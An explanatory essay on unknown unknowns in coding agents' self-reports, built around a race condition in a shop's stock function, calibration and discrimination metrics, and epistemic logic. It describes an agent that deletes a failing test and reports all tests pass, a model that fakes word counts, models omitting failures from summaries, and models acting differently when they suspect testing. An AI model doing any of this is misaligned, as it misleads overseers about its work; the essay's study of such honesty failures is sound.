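# The unknown-unknowns problem: why a model cannot report uncertainty about risks it never investigated

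## Self-reported confidence and a defect nobody looked for

An unknown unknown is a relevant question that a person or system doesn't realize it has left unanswered. The phrase comes from weapons engineering and intelligence work. It now matters for AI too, because people give whole programming tasks to coding agents (language models that read files, write code and run tests with little supervision) and then ask the agent how sure it is of the result. The answer is a self-report, which is what an agent says about its own work, including how sure it is, what it checked and what it doubts. An agent can give an honest self-report and still leave out the worst fault in its work, because it can doubt only what it has noticed.

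### Selling the last item twice

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent for a function that sells one item. The agent's function reads the stock count from the database, checks that it is above zero, records a sale, and writes back the count minus one. This works when one item is left and customers arrive one after another. The first customer gets the item, and the second customer's request reads 0 and is refused.

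Now let two customers press "buy" at nearly the same moment. Most web servers handle requests concurrently, so the steps of the two requests can interleave:

| Step | Request A | Request B | Stock figure in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 1 | | 1 |
| 2 | | reads 1 | 1 |
| 3 | finds 1 above zero | | 1 |
| 4 | | finds 1 above zero | 1 |
| 5 | sells the item | | 1 |
| 6 | | sells the item | 1 |
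| 7 | writes 0 | | 0 |
| 8 | | writes 0 | 0 |

Two customers have paid for one item. The stock figure is 0, as it would be after one proper sale, so anyone who checks only the stock table will see nothing wrong. The problem appears when someone in the warehouse tries to fill the second order.

Engineers call this a race condition, a concurrency defect in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous operations run. MITRE's *CWE-362*, the entry for this fault in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a similar example. An account holds 100. Two simultaneous requests, one to transfer 80 and one to transfer 1, both read the balance as 100. The first writes 20, then the second writes 99, when the correct balance is 19. The standard remedy is a lock that covers everything from the read to the write. In the shop, the second request would then have to wait for the first to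 finish, and it would read 0.

People make this mistake too, in software that handles real money. In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) examined 12 popular e-commerce applications, used by about two million websites in total, and confirmed 22 exploitable concurrency flaws. Nine of them let customers corrupt the inventory count. Many applications never suffer from such flaws in ordinary use because few of their requests arrive at the same moment. For many businesses, even a few sales a second would be a huge volume. To trigger eight of the flaws by hand, the researchers had to slow the traffic between application and database by 200 milliseconds. A determined attacker can instead send many requests at once. In 2014 someone sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, overdrew account after account, and took every coin the exchange held.

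A flaw of this kind is a latent defect, a fault that is present but has not yet shown itself or been found.

### What the agent tested, and what it reports

In the shop example, the agent tests its work. It sets the stock to 5, sells one item and finds 4 left. It then sets the stock to 0, tries to sell an item and gets the refusal it expected. All the tests pass, but they send only one request at a time.

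The same task included date formatting for the receipts. A test failed, the agent's fix broke the format for another country, and it took several attempts before all the tests passed. When the shop asks how sure it is, the agent reports 95% confidence in the stock code and 60% in the date formatting. Both figures are sincere, but they reflect how much difficulty the agent had with each part, and it had none with the dangerous function.

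More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because requests sent one at a time do not trigger the race, however many are sent. Even a test that opens several connections at once can miss a race with a very narrow timing window, so MITRE suggests inserting artificial delays between the statements to widen the window.

*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) describes a case similar to the shop example, in which a refund function written by a language model passes every functional test. The function credits the customer and then marks the order as refunded. If the server crashes between those two steps and an operator runs the job again, the outcome depends on a database setting that appears nowhere in the function. Under the default setting of Python's sqlite3 library, the database discards the half-finished refund and the customer gets the money once. Under the other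 common setting, which saves each statement as soon as it runs, the customer gets it twice. The researchers took 1,092 working database solutions, written by ten models, that had never left data half-updated in simulated crashes under the default setting. Under the other setting, 54% of them failed the same test, which shows that the original passes depended partly on the test environment.

No single rate describes how often an agent would write the faulty stock function, but a small probe in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) comes close. Kalumin and Deshpande asked two current models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, for database updates that could break a rule of the data, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. When the prompt left the rules out, none of the 60 answers contained any check. When the prompt listed the rules, 15 of 60 answers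 checked first and then wrote, raising an error if the check failed. The stock function follows the same pattern, which is open to a race unless the code also takes a suitable lock, as some of the 15 did. Only one answer in 60 used the database's general protection against such races. The first result shows how little gets checked when nobody raises the subject, though a model that carries out a bare instruction literally has done what the user asked.

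A model can evidently know about a class of fault and still not think of it while writing a particular function, so ignorance of concurrency is an unlikely explanation. Jain and Purandare found that leading models reliably detect data races and deadlocks in small concurrent programs, as summarised in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026). Yet race conditions and deadlocks were the most frequent concurrency faults in the model-written programs that *CONCUR* (2026) examined. In the crash experiments, asking for crash safety improved every model's code. The strong models could repair nearly all of their unsafe code but often wrote safe code only when asked.

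In the shop example, the agent didn't report the risk because it never considered two simultaneous requests. An agent may also stay silent about a risk because it noticed the risk but skipped the check, checked and missed the fault, or hid what it found.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, made the term "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing on February 12, 2002. Asked about reports that found no link between Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, he said there are things we know we know, things we know we do not know, and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He added that the last group tends to be the difficult one.

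Engineers had been talking this way for decades. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker told an audience concerned with complex weapons systems that their technical problems were either known unknowns or unknown unknowns. Hudson Drake, of the contractor North American Rockwell, wrote that year of "unanticipated unknowns", and by 1969 the aerospace industry was shortening the term to "unk-unks". A later magazine article on the industry gave the example of metal fatigue, which caused the de Havilland Comet airliner crashes in the 1950s.

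In his memoir *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld traces his use of the idea to William Graham, a former head of NASA who served with him on a ballistic missile commission in the late 1990s. The commissioners worried that some intelligence briefers, having no information about a possible activity, inferred that it had not happened and would not. Some foreign missile programmes turned out to be further along than those briefers had thought. Anyone who reads "all tests pass" as "there is no defect" makes the same inference.

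In the shop, the date formatting involves a known unknown, which is a question the agent knows it has not answered. The agent has seen the format break for one country and suspects it might break for another. What happens when two requests arrive together is an unknown unknown. The agent has not thought of that event, so it has not assigned it any probability, not even a low one.

An engineer named D'Appolonia used a narrower definition of unknown unknowns in evidence to a 1979 public inquiry into uranium mining in British Columbia. Under this definition, known unknowns are conditions that an expert could reasonably anticipate, and unknown unknowns are those that nobody could anticipate from past experience or investigation. The race in the stock function would not be an unknown unknown in this sense, since it is a textbook fault with its own catalogue number. But what the profession knows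 doesn't matter for a self-report, because the agent reports on what it had in mind while it worked. The race can be an unknown unknown to the agent even if it is routine to the database engineer who reads the code. It stops being one for the agent as soon as somebody asks what would happen if two customers bought at once.

### Calibration

One failure cannot show whether the agent's 95% was wrong, because something that is 95% likely to work will fail one time in twenty. A stated probability can only be judged as part of a record of many predictions and their outcomes.

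An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. An agent that reports 90% confidence in each of 100 functions is calibrated if 90 of them work and overconfident by 20 points if only 70 do. AI agents usually err toward overconfidence.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) gives the standard recipe: sort the pieces of work into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In symbols,

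ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where bin b holds n_b of the N pieces of work. Say an agent has delivered 100 functions. It gave 95% to 60 of them, of which 54 work, a success rate of 90%. It gave 60% to the other 40, of which 28 work, a rate of 70%. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Zero would be perfect.

### Discrimination

A reviewer who wants to find the faulty functions needs discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to correct work than to incorrect work. The common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect separation,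 and 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance.

Suppose an agent gives three working functions confidence scores of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two faulty functions scores of 70% and 50%. There are six ways to pair a working function with a faulty one, and the working function has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 60% against 70%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In the shop example there is only one pair. If the date formatting turns out to be fine, the agent ranked the two backwards, giving 60% to the working code and 95% to the faulty code.

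An agent can be perfectly calibrated even if its reported confidence doesn't distinguish working code from faulty code. Suppose an agent writes 100 functions, 90 of which work, and reports 90% confidence in each. Its ECE is zero, and its AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.5. A reviewer who has time to read only ten functions can't use these reports to choose which ten, and will on average find one of the ten faulty functions, the same as by picking at random.

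Suppose a second agent with the same success rate reports 99% for each of the 90 working functions and 98% for each of the ten faulty ones. Its average confidence is far too high, and its ECE, computed with a single bin from 90% to 100%, is about 0.09. But its AUROC is 1, so a reviewer who reads the ten functions with the lowest scores will find every fault.

Real systems come close to the first of these agents. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested confidence scores for DeepSeek-Coder, a small open coding model, on 971 Python tasks, of which it solved 35.6%. They computed the simplest score from the probabilities the model had assigned to its own output, then adjusted it to fit the model's success rate. This score had an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.520, so it was almost perfectly calibrated but gave almost no information about which tasks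 had failed. The model did not state these scores itself, but stated confidence can behave in much the same way.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the adjusted verbal confidence of small Qwen models with a different signal, how far ten sampled answers to the same question agreed. They used a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. It starts from the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and splits it up:

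Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here is a calibration error, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts distinguish between cases, and uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. On 842 questions, verbal confidence had the better expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.037 against 0.070, but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score. Its ECE was low because it stayed near the average success rate. Ghosh and colleagues compare it to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average.

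Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. With a record of past work, anyone can fit a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed success rate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this for GPT-5.2-Codex judging finished code changes and brought its ECE down to 0.01. But a rising curve cannot reorder the scores, so the correction could not improve the AUROC, which was only 0.58. The same correction helps far more with agents like those described in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), whose confidence was useful for ranking but consistently above the observed success rate.

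Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence in each of 100 functions, and 95 of them work. The stock function is one of the five that don't. The agent's confidence was perfectly calibrated, but because it gave every function the same figure, that figure doesn't help anyone find the fault.

### Who acts on the number

This matters because people use reported confidence to decide what to check. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) modelled a person who can either keep their own answer or take an AI assistant's. The person does best by taking the assistant's answer whenever its confidence is high enough that it is more likely to be right than they are. Under that policy, discrimination can matter more than accuracy. By their formula, someone who is right 70% of the time would reach about 84% accuracy with an assistant that is also right 70% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.92, and only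 about 81% with an assistant that is right 80% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.64.

They then tested the idea on 110 people, who used an AI's answer and its confidence score to help them name the most common colour in a brief animation of moving dots. Participants did better when the scores separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply. Judging dots is very different from reviewing code, and each participant also had their own answer to rely on, which the buyer of a finished program often lacks.

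In programming, the obvious use for a model's estimate of its own success is triage. Kaddour and colleagues describe sending work with a low estimate to human reviewers and automatically accepting work with a high one. This saves scarce human attention, but it risks accepting defective code that no person has reviewed. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 publicly deployed applications written almost entirely by AI agents and found at least one security vulnerability in 91% of them.

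If the shop sets its threshold at 90%, the stock function goes live without anyone reading it, and the reviewer spends the afternoon on date formats. Without the confidence scores, the same reviewer might well have started with the code that handles stock and money.

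## Why a risk goes unreported: unaware, unchecked, missed or concealed

The shop owner has a report with 95% confidence in the stock function and nothing about simultaneous customers. The agent that wrote it may never have heard of race conditions, or it may have found the race, failed to fix it and kept quiet. The owner can't tell which from the report, and so can't tell whether to teach the agent about race conditions or monitor it for deception.

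### Five agents and one missing warning

An agent with no concept of a race condition treats a program as a list of steps that run from top to bottom, and doesn't consider that another copy of the program might run between those steps. It truthfully describes the function, lists the passing tests and reports 95% confidence. If the owner asks whether simultaneous access could cause problems, the agent has no answer. Its report will change only when somebody teaches it what a race is, for instance by walking it through two interleaved requests step by step. Few current models lack the concept of a race condition, but any model could lack the concept of a kind of fault that engineers first described after its training data ended.

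More likely, the agent understands race conditions but didn't think of them while writing this function, because it was focused on what happens when the stock reaches zero. This is the agent in the original shop example. Its truthful report is the same as the ignorant agent's, including the 95%, but a single question could change it. If the owner asks what happens when two customers buy the last item at once, the agent can notice the missing lock and either add one or withdraw its 95%. Strong models responded to this kind of prompting in the crash experiments.

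Now suppose the agent did think of simultaneous customers but did not check what would happen, perhaps because its test database accepted only one connection at a time. It can still report that it has not tested simultaneous purchases, that the function takes no lock, and that the shop may therefore sell an item twice. It might underestimate the chance of this, but the owner would know where to look. With more time or a better test setup, the agent could find out whether double sales occur.

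Another agent checks for the race by sending fifty pairs of simultaneous purchases to the function on its own machine. The database there replies so fast that the requests never overlap, so the agent sees no double sales. It can truthfully report that it tested for the race and found nothing. For the owner, that may be worse than no mention at all, because it is a reason to stop looking. The report would be much more useful if it added that the test used fifty pairs, a local database and no artificial delay, because a database engineer would know from those details that the test was weak. Reminding this agent about races won't help much, because it thinks it has dealt with them. It needs a stronger test, such as one with the delays that MITRE suggests.

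The last agent sees its function sell one item twice, tries several times to fix the bug and fails, then deletes the failing test and reports that all the tests pass. It knows enough to report truthfully that the function oversells and that it could not fix the bug. The risk will stay hidden unless the agent becomes willing to disclose it or somebody catches the deletion in the log of the agent's commands.

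That log would often show which of the five things happened. A skipped check may appear in the agent's written reasoning, and a weak or deleted test will appear among its commands. But the log looks the same whether the agent had no concept of race conditions or forgot about them, so the owner can tell which only by asking the agent.

### Considering a risk and investigating it

An agent can report uncertainty about something it never investigated. The agent with the single-connection database investigated nothing, but it could still write a precise warning because it had thought of the question. Such warnings also take little effort. Without running any test, the same agent could add that the payment provider might time out halfway through a sale or that an impatient customer might press the button twice.

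An agent can also investigate a risk by accident, because a broad test can expose faults that nobody had in mind. Suppose the agent wants to know how fast the checkout is, so it sends 200 orders at once for an item with 100 in stock, and afterwards the orders table holds 130 sales. The agent meant only to measure speed, but it has also tested for a race condition. If it compares the number of sales with the stock, it will have a defect to report.

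An honest self-report therefore omits a particular risk when the agent never thought of it and no test happened to reveal it, which is a narrower condition than never having investigated it.

### Attending, conceiving and processing

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) distinguishes three senses of "aware". Saying that an agent is aware of something can mean that the agent is attending to it, has the concepts needed to think of it, or is able to process it.

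Their example of attention comes from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes draws Inspector Gregory's attention to what the dog did in the night-time. Gregory objects that the dog did nothing, and Holmes replies that this was the curious incident. Gregory understood what it meant for a dog to do nothing, but he hadn't attended to it until Holmes brought it up. The agent that forgot about simultaneous customers is in Gregory's position, and the clue in the stock function is also an absence, a missing lock.

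Attention in this sense is different from knowledge. Fritz and Lederman point out that their readers know there are more than four stars in the universe, but were probably not attending to the number of stars until they read about it. Similarly, an agent can know that web servers handle requests concurrently and still write the whole stock function without attending to that fact.

They also treat attention as an attitude to questions. In their view, an agent attends to a question exactly when it attends to every partial answer to it, so an agent considering "can two customers buy the last item?" has both yes and no in mind. If an agent never raised the question, it has neither answer in mind, so its silence doesn't mean it thinks there is no race condition.

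To conceive of something, a person needs the concept of it. Someone who has the concept of a sheep but not of a black hole can wonder whether there is a sheep nearby but not whether there is a black hole, whatever they turn their attention to. An agent that has never met the idea of a race likewise can't wonder whether there is one.

The "process" sense goes back to the logicians Fagin and Halpern, who suggested that an agent could count as aware of a statement if it can compute, within some limit on time or memory, whether the statement is true. Gregory can think about the dog but might fail to work out a very long logical formula built from sentences about it.

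The stock function shows how quickly an agent reaches such limits. Two requests of four steps each can interleave in 70 orders, and only the two in which one request finishes before the other starts are safe. Ten requests can interleave in more than 10^34 orders. An agent can understand the question "does any of these orders sell the item twice?" but be unable to try them all. A good engineer avoids the enumeration by reasoning about locks. If an agent gives up on the enumeration and knows it did, it can report the gap. If it tries a handful of orders and assumes they cover every case, it may miss the fault and still report that it checked.

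### Retrievable and unretrievable unknowns

A second way to sort these cases is by whether a reminder would help. *Known Unknowns*, a psychological study of human confidence by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, divides unknown unknowns into two kinds. A person overlooks a retrievable unknown but could recognise it as missing if prompted. To recognise an unretrievable unknown, the person would first have to learn why the evidence matters.

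Walters and colleagues give the example of an intelligence analyst estimating whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. If she asks herself whether Iraq has enriched uranium and realises she doesn't know, that is a known unknown. If she knows that a bomb needs enriched uranium but doesn't think of it during the estimate, it is a retrievable unknown. For a non-expert who doesn't know that nuclear weapons require it, it is unretrievable, and asking them to think about what is missing could never bring it out. The researchers therefore predict that asking this will reduce misplaced confidence only in people with enough expertise to recognise the gap, though their experiments tested the effect of asking and not the role of expertise.

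Applied to the five agents, the two distinctions come out like this:

| What the agent did about the race | Sense of awareness it lacks (Fritz and Lederman) | Kind of unknown (Walters and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Had no concept of it | Conceiving | Unretrievable |
| Had the concept, never thought of it here | Attending | Usually retrievable |
| Thought of it, did not check | None, or processing if the check was too hard | Known unknown |
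| Checked and missed it | Often processing | The agent thinks it has the answer, but the weakness of its test may be a retrievable unknown |
| Found it and kept quiet | None | Not an unknown |

The table includes the word "usually" because the two schemes don't line up exactly. The non-expert may know what enriched uranium is and lack only the fact that bombs need it. Similarly, a coding agent can understand race conditions very well but wrongly believe that this shop's server takes one request at a time. If asked what it might have overlooked, it would have no reason to bring up simultaneous customers. It has the concept, but the unknown is unretrievable until somebody mentions how the server works. The refund function in *Safe by Accident* had a similar problem with an unseen database setting. This may well be the more common kind of unretrievable unknown for coding agents, because they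 have learned the general concepts but often haven't seen the system their code will run on.

Known unknowns can also be more or less specific. Walters and colleagues give the example of someone predicting a football game, who may know that the starting quarterback's health is in doubt, or may know only that they don't understand how the two teams match up. The paper leaves open which kind of thought does more to correct confidence. In the shop, "I haven't tested two purchases at the same moment" is specific, and "I don't know how this behaves under real traffic" is general. The agent that never thought of the race can write only the general sentence, but that sentence is true and might lead a reviewer to find the race.

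### Training a model to confess

An agent's report is honest if it matches what the agent believes, even if those beliefs are wrong or incomplete. Concealing a known risk is the clearest breach of honesty. Not mentioning a check that the agent knows it skipped can also be dishonest, if the report leaves the owner thinking that the agent did the check.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models directly for honesty. After answering, the model receives an instruction to write a confession. In it, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether the answer satisfied each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. During training, a separate model scores only the confession, based on how completely it lists those instructions, how accurate its analysis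 is and how well it covers uncertainties. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, and nothing the model admits counts against it.

Rewarding a model's confession separately from its answer is meant to remove a conflict of incentives. Ordinary training combines correctness, helpfulness, safety and style into one reward, and some mixtures reward a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance. When the confession is rewarded only for honesty, a model that took a shortcut in its answer still gains by admitting it.

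In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its private reasoning that exact counts would be hard to guarantee, then wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences as if it had counted. In its confession, a second output, it reported that it had not complied. The model had considered the risk, had not properly checked the counts, and had hidden that in its answer, so it had something to disclose in an honest confession.

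OpenAI applied the method to a version of GPT-5 Thinking and tested the model on tasks designed to provoke scheming, hacking, broken instructions and hallucination. Across all answers, including compliant ones, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it was 4.4% on average. If the model had complied half the time, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations, and if it had complied nine times in ten, 44%.

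The incentive to confess honestly seems to hold even when the judge can be fooled. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the main answers and the confessions. The main answers got worse according to a stronger evaluator, while the weak judge scored them higher. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model was admitting nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is easier than inventing a coherent story that gets past a judge. It calls the work a proof of concept, with limited training and data.

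OpenAI also examined the confessions that failed. Almost all failed because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake, and few because of deliberate deception. This is what one would expect if honesty and awareness are separate, since training removed much of the concealment and the remaining errors were mostly ones the model could not recognise.

The agent that didn't account for simultaneous customers would probably report no problems in its confession. It might list "never sell more items than there are in stock" as an implicit objective, then mark it as satisfied because its tests show that the code correctly refuses a sale when stock is zero. The model that scores confessions could mark this one down only if it identified the risk of simultaneous customers itself or had been told about it. The training is practical because it needs no external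 record of what the answer got wrong, but without that record, an agent and a judge that miss the same risk can agree on a false report.

The form of the confession might still help. Having to write "never sell more items than there are in stock" and argue for it could remind the model of the two customers. In that case the request for a list would act as a prompt for a retrievable unknown, and any honest model might benefit, with or without confession training.

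### What the system cards measure

AI companies publish test results for new models in system cards, and Anthropic's 2026 cards include tests of whether a model admits to flawed work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, makes the same distinction between failing to notice something and failing to report it. When early Claude models left out something important, it was usually because they had not noticed it. Newer models increasingly notice but still don't mention it, perhaps because they are focused too narrowly on the task or because the information would be inconvenient to act on. Anthropic says this could count as a failure of alignment, whereas the older kind was a failure of capability. If that is right, better models will overlook less, and more of their remaining omissions will depend on how honest they are.

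The test closest to the shop's problem uses records of coding sessions that had partly failed. Tests did not pass, a requested feature was missing, or the agent had made a design decision without approval. Anthropic gave each record to the model as if the work were its own and asked for a summary without mentioning problems, sometimes adding encouragement such as "Looks like you did a great job!" Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. All of those failures were visible in the record. A race condition in code that passed every test would not be visible there, so a model could score perfectly on this test and still fail to report the risk in the stock function.

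A second test checked whether a model notices a problem nobody has warned it about. The model had to report a statistic from data in which a few measurements were broken, and the existing code turned the broken values into zeros, which distorted the result. The most common failure was to notice the questionable logic and report the number anyway, and Claude Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this. Opus 4.8 was the first model never to report a false number. The programs were small, so the problem was relatively easy to notice.

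A third test covered skipped checks. Anthropic wrote small programs in which, for example, one function silently capped a value that another function passed to it, and asked what the value would be. To answer correctly, a model had to trace the code through several files instead of guessing from the names. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was wrong 25% of the time. The question directed the model to what it needed to check, which was help the agent in the shop never got.

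Anthropic describes all of these tests as short and simple, and says they are less predictive of how models behave in the long sessions where such failures are most likely. The coding sessions in the summary test were also not the model's own work. A model may be more or less likely to report faults in its own work than in others', and this test can't show which.

Results for later models are mixed. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5, released in June, roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in overall behaviour. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a review of the June system card by the company Digital Applied, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

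Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, lists no separate test of code summaries. Anthropic found the model less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but less honest under pressure than other recent models. When a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) told it to say something it knew was false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. It declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

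Later that month, Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a good test of honest reporting because the agent can't succeed and has to decide whether to say so.

A model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested than it would in real use. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, found signs in the model's internal activity that a suspicion of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The audit is separate from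 the code-summary test, but the same concern applies there, because an agent that admits to failed tests when it suspects a grader might not admit to them when it works for a shop owner.

Even completely successful training would leave some risks unreported. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 functions, 50 of which contain a race. It found the race in 20 of them and said nothing, and it never considered a race in the other 30. The owner gets no warnings, and 5% of the functions are faulty. If training makes the agent perfectly honest, the owner gets 20 warnings, and 30 of the remaining 980 functions, about 3%, contain an unreported race. More honesty can't reduce that 3%, because the agent has already disclosed everything it knows. A question about simultaneous customers or a stronger test might reduce it. Until then, the agent can't say which 30 functions are faulty or that the fault is a race,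 though it might still suspect that it has missed something.

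## What an agent can and cannot know about its own ignorance

An agent that never thought of simultaneous customers can't warn the shop about them. It may still be able to warn that it has missed something, since people often suspect they have forgotten something without knowing what. Philosophers and economists have proved several theorems about what anyone can know of their own ignorance. These theorems confirm that an agent can't name the risk it missed, but they don't rule out that it could suspect it missed one.

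### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that the agent cannot report the race runs as follows:

1. An honest agent reports a doubt about a particular risk only if it has that doubt.
2. To doubt something in particular, an agent must have considered it.
3. The agent that wrote the stock function never considered a race.
4. So it has no doubt about a race, and none to report.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 1 is close to a definition of honest reporting. An agent with no doubts about this function could still mention races by ending every report with the same list of forty standard hazards, but the shop would soon learn to skip the list.

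One objection to premise 2 is that people have doubts they aren't thinking about. An engineer who distrusts a supplier's brakes still distrusts them while she is asleep. In that sense, an agent that knows about race conditions might already doubt the stock function, because it would express the doubt if asked. But the agent writes its report from what comes to mind, and this doubt hasn't come to mind. The premise therefore holds for an unprompted report, but prompting can change the result.

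Premise 3 describes one piece of work at one time. It stops being true when the owner asks about two customers, or when the agent thinks of them on its own.

An agent can be uncertain about what it missed, and report that uncertainty, without having a particular risk in mind. Someone who has packed for a month abroad can be fairly sure, and right, that they left something at home, without suspecting that it's the phone charger. The broader conclusion that an agent can't report any uncertainty about what it missed depends on the false premise that every doubt is about a particular risk.

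### A truth that nobody can know about themselves

One well-known proof seems to support the argument. Consider the sentence "there is a race here and I do not know it". It is true of the agent in the shop, yet the agent can never know it. Let p stand for "there is a race in the stock function" and Kp for "the agent knows that p". Suppose the agent did know the whole sentence:

1. K(p ∧ ¬Kp), by supposition.
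2. Kp, because whoever knows two things together knows each of them.
3. K¬Kp, for the same reason.
4. ¬Kp, from line 3, because nobody can know something false.

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition is impossible.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka analysed sentences of this form in 1962, and the logician Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963. It has the surprising consequence that if every truth could in principle become known to somebody, then every truth is known to somebody at some time. If every truth could become known, then "p, and nobody ever knows that p" could become known whenever it was true. The proof shows that it never can, so there are no such truths. Most philosophers would rather accept that some truths are unknowable.

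The proof applies even to the agent that thought of the race but had only a single-connection database to test with. That agent can't know "there is a race and I don't know it," because it would then know that there is a race. But it can know, and report, that it doesn't know whether there is one.

*Ignorance*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, covers the same difference. Rescher separates failing to know a truth from being unable to answer a question. A person can coherently say that they don't know whether Betty has a Buick, because they can identify the question without knowing the answer. A known unknown is a question that someone can identify but not answer.

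The proof also applies only to what the agent can know about itself at the time. A database engineer who reads the code can know that there is a race and that the agent doesn't know it. An hour later, the agent can know that there was a race and that it hadn't known. So the proof excludes only the rather odd sentence "there is a race and I don't know it" from self-reports, and a reviewer would lose little without it.

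### Ignorance of ignorance

The next question is whether an agent can know that it has an unknown unknown. Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, showed that under plausible assumptions it can't, at least for any particular p. Kit Fine is a philosopher and logician, and his results use three definitions:

- An agent is ignorant whether p if it knows neither p nor its negation. In symbols, Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p.
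- It is Rumsfeld ignorant of p if it is ignorant whether p and doesn't know that it is. In symbols, Ip ∧ ¬K(Ip).
- It is second-order ignorant whether p if it is ignorant whether it is ignorant whether p. In symbols, I(Ip).

Rumsfeld ignorance means being ignorant whether p without knowing that you are, which matches the phrase "the ones we don't know we don't know". Nobody can know that they are in that state, and the proof is the one above with Ip in place of p. To know it, an agent would have to know that it is ignorant whether p, and also know that it doesn't know that it is. Since whatever is known is true, the agent would both know and not know that it is ignorant.

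For second-order ignorance, Fine needs the extra assumption that whoever knows something knows that they know it (Kp → KKp), which gives the logical system called S4. Suppose an agent knows whether p is true. Then it knows that it knows this, so it knows that it isn't ignorant whether p, and it can't be second-order ignorant. An agent that is second-order ignorant must therefore be ignorant whether p, and since it doesn't know this about itself, it is Rumsfeld ignorant too. Conversely, a Rumsfeld-ignorant agent doesn't know that it is ignorant, and it can't know that it isn't, because it is, so it is also second-order ignorant. In S4 the two states therefore always occur together, and no agent can know that it is in either.

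The extra assumption is open to doubt. A nervous pupil may have learned the date of a battle and write it down correctly while believing that she is guessing. If she knows the date but doesn't know that she knows it, she may be unsure whether she is ignorant of it even though she isn't, and her second-order ignorance is then not Rumsfeld ignorance. Fan's *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (2025) shows, without the assumption, that an agent who is both ignorant whether p and second-order ignorant whether p is Rumsfeld ignorant. This result doesn't apply to the pupil, because she knows the date.

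A stronger assumption, that an agent always knows what it doesn't know (¬Kp → K¬Kp), would rule out unknown unknowns. Economists long built this assumption into their standard models of information, but it is plainly false of the agent in the shop.

An agent can leave Fine's black hole more easily than the name suggests. Once the owner asks about two customers, the agent knows that it doesn't know whether there is a race condition.

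An agent can also be Rumsfeld ignorant about a question it has considered at length. The agent that tested fifty pairs of purchases on a fast local database concluded that there was no race. There is one, so the agent can't know that there isn't, and it doesn't know that there is. It is therefore ignorant of whether there is a race, and it doesn't know that it is ignorant, because it thinks it has settled the matter.

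### Asserting what cannot be known

In *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, Carrara and colleagues argue that people can still justifiably assert Rumsfeld ignorance. They use a logic in which an assertion is justified when a proof of its content exists, no matter who has it. In this logic, they can express a justified assertion that an agent is ignorant whether p and doesn't know that it is ignorant. They conclude that people can justifiably assert some things that nobody in the relevant position can know, and they describe Fine's limits as "an artefact of the formal system".

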